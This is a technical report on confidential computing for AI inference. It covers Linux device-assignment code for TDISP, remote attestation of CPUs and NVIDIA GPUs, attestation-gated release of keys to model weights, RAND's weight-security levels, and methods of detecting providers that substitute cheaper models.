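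Harmless software can also break this rule. The settings that must stay fixed include the switches that let a device start memory transfers and respond to requests, and ordinary operating systems routinely change these. One of the patches in Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, AMD's proposed code for the virtual machine's side, stops Linux from needlessly touching the register that holds these switches.

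### What the virtual machine checks

The virtual machine locks the device before inspecting it. If it inspected the device first, the host could wait for the device to pass and then change its settings.

Inspection poses a problem because the virtual machine cannot communicate directly with the device. Its requests go to the hypervisor, then to the host's kernel, then to the TSM. Williams (2025) describes this path as purely a transport in the change history of the shared driver file, *kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5*. The host kernel must not depend on what the messages contain, although it blocks request types outside a fixed range.

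Arm's proposed code shows how a virtual machine can use evidence that has passed through a host it distrusts. Kumar K.V (2026), in *[RFC PATCH v4 00/11] coco/TSM*, has the virtual machine fetch four items from the host's cache:

- the device's certificates
- the record of the version, capabilities and algorithms that the two sides agreed
- the device's measurements
- the interface report, which describes the regions of device memory and registers that the virtual machine will use

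The virtual machine computes a hash of each item and compares it with a hash from Arm's trusted firmware. If the host has altered an item, the hashes will differ. The virtual machine then checks the regions in the interface report against the addresses that the host has mapped, so that the host cannot redirect it to something else undetected. The code enables direct memory access only if all these checks succeed.

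An old firmware version with a known flaw would pass these checks, so the virtual machine, or a verifier acting for it, also needs reference values for the device.

### From power-on to the first direct access

Suppose a cloud company installs an accelerator that supports all three protocols and assigns it to the virtual machine that will summarise the hospital's record. The sequence in Linux would run as follows:

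1. The accelerator starts its firmware, and the host discovers it on the PCIe bus. If both the accelerator and the platform's TSM support the protocols, Linux shows a set of security controls for it.
2. The host asks the TSM to connect. The TSM authenticates the accelerator over SPDM and sets up IDE keys at both ends of the link.
3. The host assigns the accelerator to the virtual machine. It starts out as a shared device, as Xu, in *[PATCH v3 13/13] PCI/TSM*, explains, and stays outside private memory.
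4. The virtual machine requests a lock. The host and the TSM reserve the necessary resources, tie the accelerator to this virtual machine's private memory, and move it to the locked state.
5. The virtual machine collects the evidence and checks it.
6. The virtual machine accepts the accelerator, which moves to the running state.
7. The virtual machine loads the accelerator's driver. The serving software places the record's tokens in private memory, and the driver gives the accelerator their address.
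8. The accelerator sends a read request with the T bit set. The CPU confirms that this device may read that address, decrypts the tokens from memory and sends them over the encrypted link.

The last step replaces the staging-buffer procedure for incoming data. Linux needs changes to use it, because Linux normally forces all device traffic in a confidential virtual machine through a pool of shared memory. Kardashevskiy's patches lift that requirement for devices that have completed TDISP. Kumar K.V's patches forbid accepted devices from using the shared pool at all, which guards against a driver leaving the hospital's data there in plaintext.

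### Three hosts and one Linux framework

AMD, Intel and Arm implement the TSM differently. In AMD's SEV-TIO, it is firmware on a separate security processor. In Intel's TDX Connect and Arm's CCA, it is software on the main CPU, running in a protected mode that the hypervisor can't reach. Developers from these companies and the RISC-V community are building a common Linux framework on top of the three, so that the rest of the operating system doesn't need separate code for each implementation.

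Kardashevskiy lists four phases for the work. The first covers link encryption and involves only the host. The second lets virtual machines lock and accept devices. The third enables direct access to private memory, which requires changes to KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor, and to the code that controls which memory a device can reach. The fourth adds device attestation, with certificates and measurements.

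That order suits Linux developers, who can merge each phase once it is useful. It suits the hospital less well, because a virtual machine with only the first three phases could admit a device to its private memory without a standard way to judge the device's firmware. Arm's proposal avoids this by checking the evidence as part of accepting the device.

By late 2026 the three vendors had reached different points:

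| | AMD SEV-TIO | Intel TDX Connect | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link encryption | In Linux since 6.19 | Second version of the patches in March 2026 | Left out of 6.19, with Intel's |
| Locking and accepting devices | Patches in February 2026 | Early patches | Fourth draft in April 2026 |

Williams presented the Linux 6.19 code as the result of several vendors agreeing on shared infrastructure. Three vendors had working implementations, but 6.19 included only AMD's. Xu aimed to get Intel's link encryption into Linux 7.1, a target Xu called "quite aggressive". Arm's draft follows a beta version of Arm's firmware specification, so its details could still change.

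In the summer of 2026, the shared driver file in Linux 7.2's fifth release candidate contained nothing newer than November 2025. It defined the host's operations but had only placeholders for most of what the virtual machine has to do. This is good evidence that the second phase had not reached the main Linux kernel by then, but it doesn't show whether Linux 7.3 or 7.4 includes it. Torvalds (2026) announced the second release candidate of 7.4 on 8 November in *Linux 7.4-rc2*.

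Intel's position is less clear. Hansen (2026), in *[GIT PULL] x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1*, summarises that release's changes to TDX without mentioning link encryption, although Xu had planned to submit that work by a different route. The biggest change Hansen lists is the ability to update the TDX module without rebooting. This matters for accelerators because the TDX module is Intel's TSM, and operators are more likely to patch it promptly if they can do so without interrupting customers.

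A cloud company could build a service on the unfinished host code that AMD publishes, without waiting for the main Linux kernel to include it. The hospital would then be relying on code that the kernel's maintainers had not yet accepted and that might differ between providers.

Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX after its next generation of server CPUs and concentrate on TDX, its virtual-machine approach. Planned additions to TDX include trusted input and output. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s.

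### Accelerators from other makers

Besides host support, the scheme needs an accelerator with IDE hardware, an identity certified by its manufacturer, and firmware that implements the DSM. Linux support for SEV-TIO, for instance, does not mean that an AMD GPU can join a confidential virtual machine, because SEV-TIO is a feature of AMD's CPUs.

Large cloud companies can also take a different route, because they design both the chips and the servers around them. Google announced in November 2025 that its Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on its own TPUs inside a protected environment. Google operates this service itself, and it does not let the hospital rent a TPU and attach it to its own confidential virtual machine. Amazon Web Services said in April 2024 that it planned to let customers send encrypted data directly to its Trainium2 chips, with its own staff unable to read it.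 The plan described Amazon's own Nitro security system, not TDISP.

FuriosaAI, a South Korean start-up that makes inference chips, has joined the Confidential Computing Consortium. Membership shows interest in the technology, but a buyer would still need to see documentation of the chip's security features, and then an attestation from an actual chip.

### Designs that do not wait for the chip makers

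Researchers have designed protections for accelerators that lack these features, and the designs differ mainly in which component they add to the trusted computing base.

ACAI, a 2024 design from ETH Zurich, relies on the CPU, extending the memory rules of Arm's CCA to accesses from devices. The researchers demonstrated it with a GPU and an FPGA (a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure). Because it depends on CCA, it does not work on servers with Intel or AMD processors.

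ccAI instead adds a hardware controller on the PCIe path in front of the accelerator. The controller inspects and decrypts traffic on the accelerator's behalf, so the accelerator itself needs no changes. This makes it attractive for chips that are already in data centres. However, an unmodified accelerator can only receive plaintext, so the stretch between the controller and the chip remains exposed to anyone who can tap it.

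GuardAIn, from researchers at Huawei, trusts the accelerator (one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors) and treats the whole host as hostile, so the host needs no TEE. However, it requires changes to the accelerator's firmware that only the manufacturer can make.

All three still require trusting the accelerator with plaintext. They would mostly help operators who cannot replace their hardware, whereas TDISP gives chip makers a specification to design their next generation of hardware to.

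### What a conforming device could still get wrong

TDISP governs how a device enters and leaves a virtual machine's trusted boundary, and IDE protects data only as far as the device's port. Beyond that point, the hospital depends on the device's design. An accelerator could answer every SPDM message correctly, move through the four states in the right order, and still copy the record into a part of its memory that another customer can read.

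The specification calls for a device to keep protected data isolated, but the virtual machine cannot observe whether it does. The interface report covers the regions that the virtual machine will use, not how the chip separates customers internally. Somebody still has to examine the measured firmware to find out whether it erases memory between customers or disables debugging features. The device also reports on itself through the DSM, so a flaw in the DSM could undermine the rest of the evidence.

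Differences between devices make this harder to test. Williams warns that each DSM has "its own idiosyncratic behaviors and requirements" when it changes state, which is when mistakes would be most dangerous. For example, a device that enters the error state must stop using private memory at once, even in the middle of a computation.

PCIe encryption also does not cover private links between accelerators, such as NVLink, so the manufacturer has to protect those separately.

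Even a new accelerator that followed the specifications fully would need the kind of outside examination that Gu and colleagues gave the H100. The common interface should make that work easier, because researchers could reuse their tools for the link and spend more time on the chip.

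## How a distant party checks the hardware and software

Software inside a server can inspect an accelerator directly. The hospital is outside the server and can rely only on signed messages when deciding whether to send the record. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, provides a common way to describe such decisions in its remote attestation procedures (RATS) architecture.

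### Roles and messages

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, divide the work among several roles, and one company can play more than one of them:

| Role | Task | Who plays it for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server, including its CPU, virtual machine and GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The makers of the CPU and the GPU |
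| Reference value provider | Supplies known-good measurements | The chip makers for their firmware, and the model owner for the serving software |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A chip maker, the cloud company, the hospital or a third party |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The hospital |

Evidence is a set of claims the attester makes about itself, such as measurements and configuration settings. In an endorsement, a manufacturer or other endorser vouches for something the evidence alone cannot establish. For example, a manufacturer's certificate can confirm that a particular signing key exists only inside a genuine chip. The verifier checks the evidence against the endorsements and reference values, then issues an attestation result, which may be a simple pass or fail or a longer list of findings.

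The verifier and the relying party each apply their own rules, so the hospital can reject a server that the verifier has approved. The model owner can also be a relying party, if it releases the key to its weights only after a positive result.

The result can reach the hospital in two ways. In the "passport" model, the server sends its evidence to a verifier and receives a result, which it shows to anyone who asks. In the "background-check" model, the server gives its evidence to the hospital, which forwards it to a verifier. The passport model suits a service with many customers, because one result can serve all of them. The background-check model gives the hospital more control over which verifier it uses and how recent the evidence is.

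### Tokens and manifests

These messages need formats that different companies' software can read. *RFC 9711* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues) defines the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a set of claims about a device packaged as a standard web token. EAT has been an IETF Proposed Standard since April 2025. NVIDIA uses it to return results, with one token for the whole request and another for each GPU or switch.

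The format for reference values and endorsements is less settled. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) specifies one, called CoRIM. The draft dated 1 November 2026 was in the working group's last call for comments, and the group intends it to become a Proposed Standard.

CoRIM allows for servers with parts from many suppliers. Ideally, each supplier publishes reference values only for the components it knows best, and the verifier combines them. A reference value can be an exact hash or a rule, such as a minimum security version, which lets the verifier accept new firmware while rejecting releases with known flaws.

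### Checking an H100

Gu and colleagues intercepted the H100's attestation reports and certificates, so they describe the verifier's side from observation. They inferred some of what they say about the GPU's interior.

NVIDIA burns a secret device identity key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it derives a second key, the attestation key, from its fused secret and measurements of its early firmware, so different firmware should produce a different attestation key. The GPU signs its reports with the attestation key and uses the device key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verifier checks that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report.

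The check then runs as follows:

1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The attestation and device identity certificates come from the GPU, and the provisioner, model and root certificates come from NVIDIA's driver.
2. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
3. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks NVIDIA's online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
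4. It requests the GPU's report and checks the signature using the attestation certificate.
5. It reads the driver and start-up firmware versions from the report and fetches NVIDIA's signed manifests for them. Each manifest has its own certificate chain, which the verifier also checks.
6. It compares the report's measurements with the values that the manifests allow. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.

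One mismatch is enough for the verifier to conclude that the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU's "ready" bit.

Each stage of start-up measures the next one before running it, but nothing measures the first stage. On the H100, that stage is code in read-only memory, and the verifier has to trust NVIDIA that it works properly. NVIDIA also certifies the keys, answers the revocation queries and publishes the reference values. The procedure can detect a cloud company loading altered firmware, but it offers little protection against mistakes or dishonesty by NVIDIA.

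### Two proofs, tied together

The GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware and configuration, but the record passes through the virtual machine first. A cloud company could present a genuine H100's report while processing the record in an ordinary virtual machine whose memory the host can read. With only the CPU's report, a protected virtual machine could pass the record to a GPU with confidential mode turned off.

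Intel (2026) therefore describes GPU-only attestation as incomplete and recommends a composite check of the CPU and GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential services on server clusters, treats the CPU as the trust anchor and includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for the whole machine.

On an Intel server, the TDX module measures the virtual machine's initial contents when it creates the machine. Software can add measurements of later stages to four runtime registers. The CPU's signed report, called a quote, contains these measurements and a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill as it likes. The field can hold a hash of a larger block of data, which gives one way to tie the two proofs together:

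1. The verifier sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce, as a challenge.
2. The virtual machine passes the nonce to the GPU, which includes it in its signed report, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes.
3. The virtual machine hashes the nonce, the GPU's report and a public key of its own, and puts the hash in the 64-byte field.
4. The platform signs the quote, and the virtual machine sends both reports to the verifier.
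5. The verifier checks both signatures and recomputes the hash. If the hashes match, the measured virtual machine must have put that GPU report forward in answer to this challenge.

Without the nonce, the cloud company could change the server's software and replay an old pair of good reports.

The nonce alone does not prove that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine. Suppose the company has a server A, which runs a genuine confidential virtual machine with an unprotected GPU, and a server B, which has a GPU in confidential mode. The company sends the same nonce to both servers, then combines A's CPU quote with B's GPU report. Both are fresh and correctly signed, but the record would go to A's unprotected GPU. Intel's documentation allows the GPU in a composite check to be "local or remote", so a verifier should not assume that two valid reports come from one machine.

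Even with the hash, a virtual machine could present a report that the host relayed from another GPU. The measured software must therefore also confirm that the GPU that signed the report is the one at the other end of its encrypted session. The verifier relies on the software to do this correctly.

The hospital also has to know that its connection ends in the virtual machine that produced the reports. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* working group is writing a protocol for that.

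#### A common format for the combined result

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a shared format for the result of a combined check on Intel virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*). Under their rule, a relying party should release secrets only if the verifier has established that every component is trustworthy and bound to the others.

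An optional field in the format records whether the components are "provably bound" to each other, as true, false or unknown. A careful hospital would reject any result in which this field is missing or is not set to true.

The proposal also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data with each other over links such as NVLink, so it does not cover the usual way of serving a model too large for one GPU. A hospital sending a record to such a model would need separate assurance about those links. NVIDIA's own results can identify the connections between GPUs and switches, but this claim is optional as well.

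In May 2026, the proposal from Kostal and colleagues was still an individual draft that no IETF working group had adopted. A revision followed in July.

#### How fresh is fresh?

A nonce shows that the attester signed the evidence after receiving the challenge, but not when it took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may save values at start-up and sign them much later. Their architecture also allows signed timestamps, but many TEEs have no clock inside the protected environment and cannot rely on time supplied from outside it.

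Other messages can go stale too. The verifier uses a separate nonce when it queries NVIDIA about revoked certificates, so that no one can replay an answer that predates a revocation. The attestation result has its own expiry time. In the sample from Kostal and colleagues, this is eight hours after the result takes effect. If someone attaches another GPU during those hours, the result no longer describes the machine. The proposal requires the platform to block such changes.

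According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests. A hospital that sends a record weeks later may therefore be relying on an old check unless it asks for a new one.

### Who runs the verifier

The choice of verifier determines who could give the hospital a false result:

| Who runs the verifier | Whom the hospital has to trust with the verdict | Main drawback |
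|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The chip maker | One company makes the chip, supplies its reference values and judges the evidence |
| Cloud company | The cloud company | The hospital wanted attestation so that it would not have to take this company's word |
| Hospital | Its own staff and computers | It has to maintain the software, rules and reference values |
| Independent service | That service | It still depends on the chip makers' certificates and reference values |

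NVIDIA runs a cloud service that checks GPU evidence and returns signed tokens, so customers don't have to run their own system. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* labels this the most secure option. The service adds no independent check on NVIDIA, so the label is hard to justify for customers worried about NVIDIA. Other customers have to trust NVIDIA only a little more, because they already depend on it for the chip and its keys.

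Intel's service checks the CPU's quote itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token. Intel can instead run a local GPU verifier, which avoids the live request to NVIDIA's verifier but still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data. Intel's service is independent of the cloud company and NVIDIA, but not of the CPU's maker, which is Intel itself.

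Some cloud companies offer their own verifiers. Alibaba Cloud, for example, has one for both Intel virtual machines and NVIDIA GPUs. This is convenient, but the hospital would be relying on the cloud company's own verdict. The RATS architecture suggests a partial remedy: the verifier runs in an attested environment, and the relying party checks it before accepting its results. The hospital would then need some other way to do that check.

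A customer can also run Trustee, an open-source verifier that releases secrets to software that passes its checks. NVIDIA tells customers to install it in a trusted environment, which rules out an ordinary server under the cloud company's control. Customers who follow NVIDIA's instructions then configure Trustee to send GPU evidence to NVIDIA's cloud service, so they control whether secrets are released but rely on NVIDIA to judge the GPU.

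### What a matching measurement proves

Suppose both proofs pass, with a fresh nonce and a verifier that the hospital trusts. Before the hospital can send its record and use the summary with confidence, four things have to be true:

1. The hardware is genuine.
2. The hardware has loaded known software.
3. That software is correct.
4. The service behaves well when it handles real records.

#### Genuine hardware

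A valid signature on an attestation report shows that whoever made the report had access to a key that the manufacturer had certified. This is good evidence that the report came from the chip, but only while the key stays inside it. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can forge evidence if they compromise the key or the process that installs it. Laboratory attacks have extracted secret keys from some secure hardware.

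An organisation may reasonably trust a device on its own premises but not an identical one elsewhere, because physical possession makes many attacks easier. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's attestation does not establish where a machine is. The paper proposes identifying individual GPUs by small differences in their memory timing and adding evidence of their network location.

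#### Known software

A matching hash is strong evidence that the hardware loaded a particular piece of software, but only if that software was measured. NVIDIA's current list has 31 claims for each GPU, covering its identity, certificates, firmware versions, secure boot, debugging status and measurements. None identifies the AI model, its weights or the serving software.

Evidence about those has to come from the virtual machine. For example, if its software loads the weights from a disk after start-up, the quote will not identify them unless that software also records their hash.

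The reference value for the serving software usually comes from the model owner. A match then shows that the server runs what the model owner published. The hospital also needs someone to confirm that the source code produces the published hash.

Known software may also be out of date. In the sample result from Kostal and colleagues, the overall verdict is "affirming", the label for a pass. But the sample also lists the CPU platform's status as "OutOfDate", with two Intel security advisories, and shows that the verifier found no reference values for the GPU's fuses and some of its firmware. A hospital that read only the overall verdict would miss both problems. The sample was made up for illustration, and the method for calculating the overall verdict is still unsettled in the draft.

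#### Correct software

Attestation cannot show that software is sound, because a flawed program has a hash just as a sound one does. Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in how NVIDIA's released software communicates with the H100. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU System Processor, but leaves most of the surrounding data readable in shared memory. A hostile host could follow the driver's activity from this data. It could also change the pointers that mark the next command to read or write, so that the GPU skips, repeats or reorders commands.

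They also found that large memory transfers take measurably longer than small ones, so the host could infer how much data is moving. A server with these weaknesses could still pass attestation, because the manifests only record what NVIDIA released, which may itself have faults.

CPU platforms have the same problem. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four of flaws in Intel's TDX. A verifier can reject older firmware once the manufacturer has fixed a flaw, but the vulnerable version passes verification until somebody discovers the flaw.

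#### Good behaviour

The verifier compares hashes and settings but does not observe what the service does with a record. NVIDIA says that attestation provides independent confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". Within the limits above, the procedure supports the first two claims but not the third.

Software can also work as its developer intended and still be bad for the hospital. It might keep a copy of every prompt, or run a model that leaves a patient's allergy out of the summary. A hash of the weights can confirm which model is running, but somebody has to test the model to learn how accurate it is.

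Some researchers want to attest more than software integrity. PAL*M (2026) proposes attesting properties of large generative models. Bursell suggests training a model inside a TEE and embedding the resulting certificate in the inference system, so that users can trace an answer back to the training data. This would tell the hospital where its model came from, but would not guarantee good summaries.

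## Serving a model without exposing its weights or the prompts

Attestation protects a secret only if its owner withholds it until the check succeeds. In confidential inference, the model owner withholds the key to the weights, and a user such as a hospital withholds the patient record in its prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design that covers both secrets. Because their work is a design analysis, it can show where a service might leak data, but it can't show how often real services leak it.

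### The reference design

The design has three components: an inference service, a procedure for supplying the model, and an environment for building the software.

The inference service runs on the cloud company's host, where a program inside a TEE, which the paper calls an enclave, loads and runs the model. Ordinary programs on the host start the enclave and carry its messages through a tunnel, which is the enclave's only connection to the outside.

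The enclave program can't contain any of the model owner's secrets, because it isn't encrypted and anyone with a copy can reverse-engineer it. It therefore has to be generic, and the weights and architecture arrive later as encrypted data. The same program can serve many models and may rarely need to change, which makes it easier to audit.

To supply a model, its owner encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. Unless the owner also trained the model inside a TEE, unencrypted weights existed before this step, and the owner has to destroy the remaining unencrypted copies or guard them just as closely.

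The build environment turns source code into the enclave program. An attacker who controls it can add code that leaks the weights. Attestation would then report the altered program's hash, which is also the hash everyone expects.

### How the enclave gets the key to the weights

A key service stores keys and uses them on behalf of approved callers. Model owners commonly encrypt the weights with a data key, then encrypt ("wrap") the data key with a master key that stays in the key service. The enclave obtains the data key as follows:

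1. Programs on the host copy the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key into the enclave.
2. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
3. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key service. It sends the wrapped data key and an attestation that includes the temporary public key.
4. The key service checks the attestation's signature and compares the measurements with those the model owner has approved.
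5. If they match, the key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

The host carries all these messages, but it can't read the data key, because the reply is encrypted with the enclave's temporary public key and only the enclave can decrypt it. The host also can't substitute its own public key, because the hardware has signed the enclave's key as part of the attestation.

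The measurements also have to be specific enough to distinguish programs running on the same machine. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in a system for licensing weights to customers who run the model on their own servers. The attestation covered the whole virtual machine at launch, so two programs that started later on the same machine had identical attestations, and either could have fetched the other's secrets. The company had to give each program its own identity, and it now refuses the key even to an approved program started with different options.

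If the model owner replaces a flawed enclave program but leaves the old hash on the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and obtain the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". They advise logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

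#### Where to put the key service

Suppose an attacker takes over the administrator account that the model owner uses on the cloud. What the attacker can do depends on where the key service runs:

| Location of the key service | What the attacker could do | Main drawback for the model owner |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | Edit the access policy, copy the encrypted weights from storage and decrypt them | The cloud company could also use the key |
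| The model owner's machine, outside that cloud | Copy the encrypted weights, but not edit the policy; decrypting them would take a flaw in the key service or its connection | The owner has to build a secure key service and check attestations correctly |
| Inside the TEE | Copy the encrypted weights or switch the enclave off | Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key may last only as long as the enclave keeps running |

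The cloud company's key service is the most convenient option, and some cloud key services already support rules for enclaves. But a single policy edit would expose the weights without any attack on the enclave, so this option is unsuitable for a model owner who distrusts the cloud company.

In all three cases the attacker can keep the encrypted copy and wait for a stolen key or a break in the encryption.

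### Where the prompt becomes readable

The hospital's record needs the same protection with every request. If the encrypted connection ends at the provider's front end, the model owner may still be unable to read the record, but the cloud company can.

With end-to-end encryption, the record stays encrypted until it is inside the enclave:

1. The enclave sends the hospital an attestation that includes a public key.
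2. The hospital's software checks the attestation.
3. It encrypts the record with a new key, then encrypts that key with the enclave's public key.
4. The front end and the host pass along ciphertext that they can't read.
5. The enclave decrypts the record, runs the model and encrypts the summary for the hospital.

The hospital can instead leave the decryption key with a key service that releases it only to an approved enclave. Anyone who can edit that service's policy could then read the record, just as with the weights.

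The hospital would see an encrypted connection in either case. To tell the two cases apart, it has to check that the key it encrypts to belongs to the attested enclave.

### Why somebody has to read the code

End-to-end encryption doesn't help if the enclave program writes every prompt to a log that its developer can read. Attestation can't rule this out, so somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the program was built from it.

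Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to give access to the source code. The model owner and the cloud company can share it only with each other, which leaves the hospital relying on them, or they can publish it so that the hospital or an expert it trusts can read it too.

Whoever compiles the program could still add something that isn't in the source. The paper gives three ways to check:

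- **Reproducible builds.** The same source always produces exactly the same file, so anyone can rebuild the program and compare hashes. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the final enclave image.
- **Binary comparison.** Analysts use specialised tools to compare the compiled program with the source. This takes more judgement than comparing two hashes.
- **An outside builder.** An independent group or open-source project builds the program and publishes its own checks. The other parties then have to trust that group.

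Reproducible builds give the strongest assurance because the hospital doesn't have to trust any particular builder. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch can expose a substitution. Reproducible builds don't cover the processor's closed firmware.

Build tools and outside libraries need checking as well. At a security conference in 2016, researchers showed that build tools for Intel's SGX were downloaded over an unencrypted web connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND judged that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on so many other packages.

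Each update has a new hash, and a provider could approve a malicious version and run it only for one hospital. A transparency log, a public list that allows additions but not deletions, makes this harder to hide. If the hospital's software accepts only hashes on the list, the provider has to publish the malicious version's hash there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes also publishing the enclave's base image, build scripts and hashes, so that outsiders can rebuild the logged software. The log can't prevent a bad release, and somebody still has to inspect the entries.

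### RAND's security levels for model weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, from SL1 for amateur attackers to SL5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SL4 assumes less determined state-backed attackers. The experts disagreed about much of what SL4 and SL5 require, and confidential computing was one of only two points on which they overwhelmingly agreed. However, in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production on GPUs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranked confidential computing fourth in importance.

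At SL4, RAND sets three conditions for the TEE that holds the weights:

| RAND's condition | NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs |
|---|---|
| It protects against physical attacks | Not met: NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and the GPU's main memory holds plaintext |
| It generates the key that encrypts the weights, and the key never leaves it | Possible if the operator puts the key service inside the TEE |
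| It runs only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's answers | Partly met: the GPU accepts only signed firmware, but it depends on the CPU's TEE to check the programs that run the model |

The condition on keys rules out the two other locations for the key service, even the model owner's own machine.

In addition to a TEE, RAND's SL4 calls for hardware that limits how much data can leave the protected installation, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a model with one terabyte of weights, that comes to about 1.6 kilobytes, or roughly 400 tokens, per second. Such a limit would make theft very slow, but a busy public service would need many separate installations. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and its experts disagreed about whether such limits are workable at all.

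SL5 offers two ways to store the weights. One is a completely isolated network from which no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month. The other is a new kind of hardware module that keeps the weights permanently inside a TEE. The module could run and fine-tune the model, but its hardware would prevent it from outputting the weights. It would also need a tamperproof enclosure. RAND specifies "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, but that standard has only four levels. In 2024, RAND knew of no such module and considered SL5 unachievable.

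### Whether present accelerators are good enough

The most detailed follow-up is a preliminary draft from March 2026 by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft would require each accelerator to:

- store its own identity and encryption keys where the host can't reach them
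- control access to its memory without depending on software on the host
- encrypt its links to other accelerators
- resist physical tampering wherever data is in plaintext
- check a signature on all the code it runs, including the programs that make up the model's computation

Current chips fall short. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's TEE, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. NVIDIA has not given enough detail about its newer Rubin chips to show whether they also fall short.

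No current chip prevents what the draft calls composition attacks. An accelerator runs a model as a long series of small operations. Each may be authorised and harmless by itself, but a hostile host could run them in an order that leaks the weights. One remedy is firmware that accepts only an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Another is to merge the operations into a few larger programs that experts can check as a whole. The draft leaves open whether either approach would work for training and for research on a model's internals.

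*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports that at the start of 2026 public documents showed native support for confidential computing only in NVIDIA's GPUs. It adds that a Google representative confirmed in October 2025 that the company's TPUs lacked it. If a developer runs the same model on several kinds of chip, its weights are only as secure as they are on the least protected chip.

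Even a chip that met every requirement in the draft would not give the hospital access to this form of SL5, because the draft covers a network with no external connections, mainly for a developer's internal research. RAND's proposed hardware module would allow public access, but nobody is known to have built one.

New hardware features take years to develop. Without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before developers reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force's leader estimated in *Security*, an undated talk, that most leading developers were around SL2 or SL3. This is an informed guess, since the companies don't publish their levels.

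RAND (2026) has extended the framework to assets other than weights, and a NIST (2026) workshop in July included sessions on the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3.

### Proving which model answered

A provider can save money by advertising a large model and answering with a smaller or more heavily compressed one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama, a family of open models, gave outputs that did not statistically match those of the published weights. A mismatch does not always prove fraud, because compression and other serving choices can change the outputs.

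Customers can test for model substitution by studying the answers, but a dishonest provider can evade many of these tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that mixing in a cheaper model at random greatly weakened statistical tests. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. The paper concluded that no software method was both widely usable and reliable against a determined provider, and that TEEs offered the strongest protection.

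Text-only tests have since improved. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. An audit uses 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in fees. When a provider replaced 10% of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier methods caught none under comparable conditions. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. However, the auditor has to score the answers with the advertised model, so an outsider can't use the method if that model's weights are secret.

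Providers can also supply evidence themselves. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular computation took place without revealing the weights, but *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) puts the overhead at 1,000 to 10,000 times the original computation. The paper's own method adds at most 2.1%. With each answer, the provider commits to a short record of the model's internal activity, which an auditor can later compare with the advertised model. Under an earlier scheme, providers supplied evidence on request after answering, so they could serve customers with a cheaper model and run the advertised one only for the checks. Committing at the time of the answer prevents this. However, the evidence is statistical and depends on someone carrying out the audits.

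Signing the answer adds even less overhead but proves much less. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed statements that link a request to its output, which can reveal tampering along the way. They don't prove which weights the provider used or whether it added hidden instructions to the prompt.

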